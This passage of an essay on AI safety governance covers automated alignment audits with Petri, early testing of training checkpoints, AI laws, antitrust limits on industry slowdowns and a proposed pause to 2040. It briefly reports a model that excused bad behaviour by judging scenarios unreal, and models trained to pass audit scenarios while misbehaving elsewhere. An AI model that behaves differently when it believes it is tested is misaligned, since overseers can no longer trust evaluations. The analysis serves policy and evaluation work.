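where n is the number of audits, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation within a group. With an invented but modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 audits are worth about 138. The researchers accordingly drew only one firm comparison from their scores. Fifty new kinds of scenario would be more valuable than another thousand versions of the old ones, but somebody has to think of them.

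That last problem is the hardest to automate. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so Petri was presumably among the checks that failed to predict the break-ins of 2026. Nobody had written a scenario that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Petri's defenders can argue that it took over the routine work, which leaves people more time to read the records and invent new tests. But people get that time only if the company doesn't use it to release sooner.

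### Testing before training is finished

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can start testing long before the model is ready. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place* suggests running Petri very early, as models come out of training, to reject badly broken ones before any person looks at them. The paper does not present this as a substitute for human judgement or for slowing releases down.

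Suppose training takes 100 days and the developer runs Petri every ten days. If a fault develops on day 35, the test on day 40 reveals it. The developer can return to the model saved on day 30, change the training and continue, having lost ten days. If the first test came on day 100, the developer might have to repeat 70 days of training. For a developer who would have fixed the fault anyway, earlier testing reduces build delay as well as release delay.

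Testing earlier would help human testers even more. GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A team could spend those two months on unfinished copies, then repeat its most revealing tests on the final model in a week. This would delay the release by one week instead of two months, and testers would have just as long to think. Early tests can also catch a model that might do harm inside the company, before anyone has decided to release it.

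However, an unfinished model may behave differently from the released one. Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real less often as training went on, so an early test would have made the finished model look worse than it was. Other faults might not appear until the last week. Repeating the tests at the end checks for faults the testers already know about but leaves little time to discover new ones, so some release delay is hard to avoid.

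Repeated testing can also make the tests less useful. If engineers adjust the training each time a model fails, they may produce a model that passes those scenarios but misbehaves in others. Developers can reduce this risk by holding some tests back until the end, preferably with an outside group that keeps them secret from the engineers. But outsiders who test unfinished models see more of a company's secrets, and companies have been reluctant to give outside testers even a few weeks with finished models.

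### Laws that apply to everyone

A legal minimum for testing puts a careful company at less of a disadvantage when it delays a release, because competitors have to accept a similar delay, but it doesn't make the testing itself faster.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is also the size of the final run in Cannell's plan.

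California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but a year later the state passed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish their procedures for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new leading model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law mostly requires companies to describe their testing, so a company that tests very little can comply by saying so, though its reputation would suffer somewhat. Neither law sets a minimum number of days for testing.

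In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the US government go further and require testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position. The accusation has some force, since rich companies can more easily pay the fixed cost of testing. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California exempts them from the heavier duties in SB 53.

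In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a legal minimum for safety helps even a company that wants to be safer than the law requires. Rivals can't go below the minimum, so the leader can exceed it by at least the size of its lead. Customers impose a minimum that works the same way when a product has to be reasonably safe to sell.

Developers outside the jurisdiction complicate this. Suppose the law makes everyone at home test for T months, and the best developer abroad is G months behind. As before, e measures how much a team resents losing. If each month of testing adds the same amount of safety, the foreign developer will stay behind as long as

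T ≤ G / e

With G at six months and e at 1, the law can require six months of testing. If it requires nine, the foreign developer can test for slightly less than three months and finish first, with a much less safe system. The longer requirement could then make the outcome more dangerous.

A country can partly address this by applying its rules to everything sold there, as the EU does. A foreign company then has to pass the tests before it can sell to European customers. Such rules don't help if the danger comes from a system that another country's developer or army uses at home.

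Laws also go out of date. Amodei worried in June that the first government actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. By METR's current estimate, the length of task that the best models can do grows tenfold in a year, so a law that listed particular tests would soon require the wrong ones. Legislators could avoid this by requiring adequate time and access for testers and letting an agency that can act quickly choose and update the tests.

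Federal legislation would still have to get past President Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation in September and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

### Agreeing to slow down

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. In July 2026, senior employees from several leading laboratories signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

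Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies. They argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are cheating their customers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". The leaders publicly favoured similar things, but the plaintiffs will have to show that this amounted to an agreement.

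Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law. By 15 September, OpenAI said it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

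American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. It is hard to justify an agreement on safety grounds under this test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defence.

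Under antitrust law, an agreement to share test results is much easier to defend than an agreement to delay products, but legal uncertainty may discourage both. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter companies from joint testing even when it would clearly do good. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may be holding back joint work on unreleased models. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide those models from competitors, so changing the law might not be enough.

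Lawfare published a proposal for Congress to protect safety work specifically, perhaps by copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. By the autumn, the idea was much less popular. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt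 to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects answers from antitrust experts chosen by the Chamber, a business lobby. They were calmer, but most of them opposed a formal exemption too. Most also thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. One expert stressed that the department would have to answer promptly, which matters when a model may be out of date in three months. The same expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against competition, and cited the engineers' case.

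The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for shared tests. A joint slowdown is harder to defend because its purpose is to reduce competition.

Even a legal agreement would be hard to keep. In Han and colleagues' example, a team gains 10 a round by secretly cutting corners against a safe rival. If cheating is caught half the time, a fine of a little over 20 would remove the gain. But a team that suspects its rival of cheating gains 30 by cheating too. If cheating is caught only a quarter of the time, the fine needed to deter that team would have to exceed 120 a round, more than the whole prize is worth. Better inspection would therefore help as much as heavier punishment, and companies can inspect one another's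 training runs more easily than they can judge the quality of one another's tests.

Amodei himself had been sceptical about voluntary restraint. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risks of AI acting on its own, and that legislation was the only solution. He also thought that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

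### A pause until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has proposed a deal that would include China, the main authoritarian competitor. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan and considers it plausible enough to aim for, but does not predict that it will happen.

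*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which the two governments make a deal that each can verify, and ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. They use the extra decade to work on alignment, spread the technology's power more widely and keep the changes reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Under the plan, AI remains part of the economy, which roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work.

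A slowdown this long would help with all three kinds of lag. A company would lose much less by holding back a finished model if its rivals weren't about to release a better one. Safety findings would also stay current for longer. If progress were three times slower, with the best models' time horizon doubling about every eleven months, a six-month study would age as little as a two-month study does now. Ten years is even long enough for the expensive kind of simbox project, which could take four years longer than its direct competitor. A single country couldn't sensibly pass a testing law that allowed for a four-year delay.

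A scenario is weak evidence that a pause would work, because whoever writes it decides what both governments do. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thinks getting so much cooperation would be impractical. He also doubts that researchers can learn much without contact with the systems they fear. The plan partly addresses this doubt by pausing at a high level of capability, which leaves researchers with powerful AI to study, but they still couldn't observe the stronger systems that the pause is meant to postpone.

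The deal might also break down halfway. If both countries had spent those years building data centres, they would restart the race with far more computing power than they started with, and progress could be faster than if they had never paused. One participant in an online discussion of the plan preferred to restrict the supply of computing power heavily and let research on better algorithms continue more slowly. They guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. If that agreement failed, neither side would have a large stock of new chips.
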